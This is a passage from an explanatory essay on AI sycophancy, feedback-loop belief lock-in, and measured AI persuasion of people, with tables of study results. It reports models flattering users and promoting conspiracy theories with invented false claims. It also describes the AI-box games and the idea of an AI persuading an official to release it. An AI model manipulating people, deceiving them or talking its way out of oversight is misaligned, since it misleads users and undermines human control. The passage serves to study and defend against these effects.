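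The comparison is only an analogy, because Prendergast's employees shade their reports for pay, while a chatbot's habits come from its training. One advantage of the chatbot is that the executive can open a new chat without stored notes and ask a neutral question, whereas she can't make her staff forget years of meetings. Agreeable advice is also better than none in the example, because the report moved her from $12 million to $11 million. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants likewise made more accurate decisions after talking to a somewhat sycophantic model.

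### Models that learn from people who learn from models

Agreement can also spread through a whole society. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues propose that language models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from what those users write. People may take each repetition as further support for those beliefs.

In the simplest case, everyone in a country puts the odds that a false claim is true at 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A model trained on their writing outputs the same odds. People treat this as independent evidence and multiply the model's odds by their own. The next model is trained on what they write afterwards.

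| Round | Odds on the false claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 3 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 4 | 657 to 1 | 99.8% |

Nobody has learned anything about the claim itself. Yet a study that was 100 times more probable if the claim were false would have cut their confidence to 1.5% at the start, and would cut it only to 87% after four rounds.

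Real users would not give a model's answer so much weight every time, and companies also train models on code, experiments and proofs, which can contradict popular opinion. Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis with simulated populations and with records of real GPT conversations. The conversations became less varied after the release of new GPT versions and remained less varied. The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. Conversations can also become less varied without containing more false beliefs, so lock-in of false beliefs in the real world is still conjecture.

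### Persuading people towards and away from the truth

Even well-informed executives are amateurs on most subjects, and researchers have measured fairly well how far AI can change an amateur's mind. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conspiracy belief fell by 20%, or about 17 points on a 100-point scale, among 2,190 Americans who each talked to GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 of them true.

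In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could do the reverse. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, but the difference in size could be due to chance. Very large changes were more often towards the truth. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

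In the last of their four experiments they used newer models with their ordinary safeguards, and told them that they could invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Tried to do so | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

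GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a capable model does not necessarily mislead people when asked to. After a model had argued for a theory, people were at most slightly more willing to post in its favour, even when they believed it more. Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them at the end of each session.

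Talking to AI can also change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Special training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The methods that worked best also made the models' claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion.

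The same research group then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models tested across the research included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

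| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

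Expertise offers some protection against persuasion by AI. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Costello and colleagues found that people with more education were slightly harder to persuade. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, though frequent users were more resistant. An executive who trusts AI because it has been right about her own business may therefore be easier for it to persuade on other subjects.

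### Could an AI produce an idea that nobody can resist?

Some people who worry about advanced AI think it will become much more persuasive than it was in these experiments. Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it became superhuman in general intelligence. The argument is that some people are much more persuasive than others, and there is no reason to think the best human has reached the limit. A far more capable system could search through millions of possible arguments, test them on simulated listeners and choose the one that works on a particular person. It might need to succeed only once, for example with the official who controls its internet access.

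Starting in 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could persuade people to release it. He played an AI locked in a box and asked volunteers, by text, to let him out. He reportedly succeeded in three of five games but never published the conversations. The games are weak evidence about a real AI because there were few volunteers and they knew that nothing dangerous would escape.

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a small version of the search by training a program to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. A small model that used the program to choose from at least twelve candidate replies shifted opinions by roughly 9 points instead of 6, which made it about as persuasive as a much larger model. The same method added less than one point on average for the leading models.

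Sceptics reply that persuasion has diminishing returns. In the same study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, raising the effect from 12 points to 24 through computing power alone would take about 35 million times as much of it:

10^(12 / 1.59) ≈ 35,000,000

That is a long extrapolation, and it assumes that future models will persuade people in the same way as today's. AI's present advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster than a person can. If so, a more capable system would still be limited by how fast people read, but it could choose better facts for the same few hundred words or win trust over months. Typical conversations in these experiments lasted 9 to 14 minutes, so they provide little evidence about an adviser that someone consults every day for years.

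Sceptics also point out that people can consult a rival system. If two systems each mislead someone on one question in ten, and their errors are independent, both will mislead her on one in a hundred. If they always make the same errors, the second system gives her no protection. Models that learn from similar text probably fall between these two cases. Brooks got a sound answer from Gemini, but only after he asked a neutral question in a new chat.

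Measurements show that AI can out-argue expert humans in short text conversations, and that most people still don't change sides completely. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. An idea that nobody can resist and a firm upper limit on persuasion are both conjecture. But a mistaken idea that moves a leader 13 points may be enough to cause a bad decision if she was already close to making it.

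### Protections for people who cannot check everything

Researchers have measured the effects of a few protections, mostly on members of the public.

| Protection | What happened | What it leaves open | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments | It raised conspiracy belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9 | The model could still mislead with selected facts | Costello and colleagues |
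| Correcting false claims straight after the conversation | Belief fell 15.4 points, to 3.2 below where it began | Somebody has to know which claims were false | Costello and colleagues |
| Limiting AI to human length and speed | Its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points | It still matched coached debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues |

Instructing the model to be accurate left its arguments against conspiracy theories about as effective as before. But the instruction helps only if whoever controls the model chooses to include it, and an official using another organisation's chatbot may have no way of knowing whether they did. The official can ask for short answers, but the researchers limited length and speed together and did not test whether shorter answers alone would help.

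For research, the best protection is to check the work itself rather than its description. Lean does this for proofs. In the study of 936 agents, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Epoch's reruns suggest also requiring a log of every run and repeating the winning one with fresh random numbers. A useless method that was 1.5 points ahead by luck would, on average, lose its whole lead in the repeat.

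Many of a leader's decisions can't be checked by running a test. Prendergast's model suggests that she should withhold her opinion until she has the advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that chatbots agree more when they have a profile of the user also supports this. She could also write down her own estimate beforehand, to see how far the advice moved her, and ask a second system to assess the plan without showing it the first one's answer. Nobody has yet tested this combination on executives. Having several opinions didn't stop the agents from favouring their most lenient reviewer, so she should decide before reading the answers what objection would make her stop.
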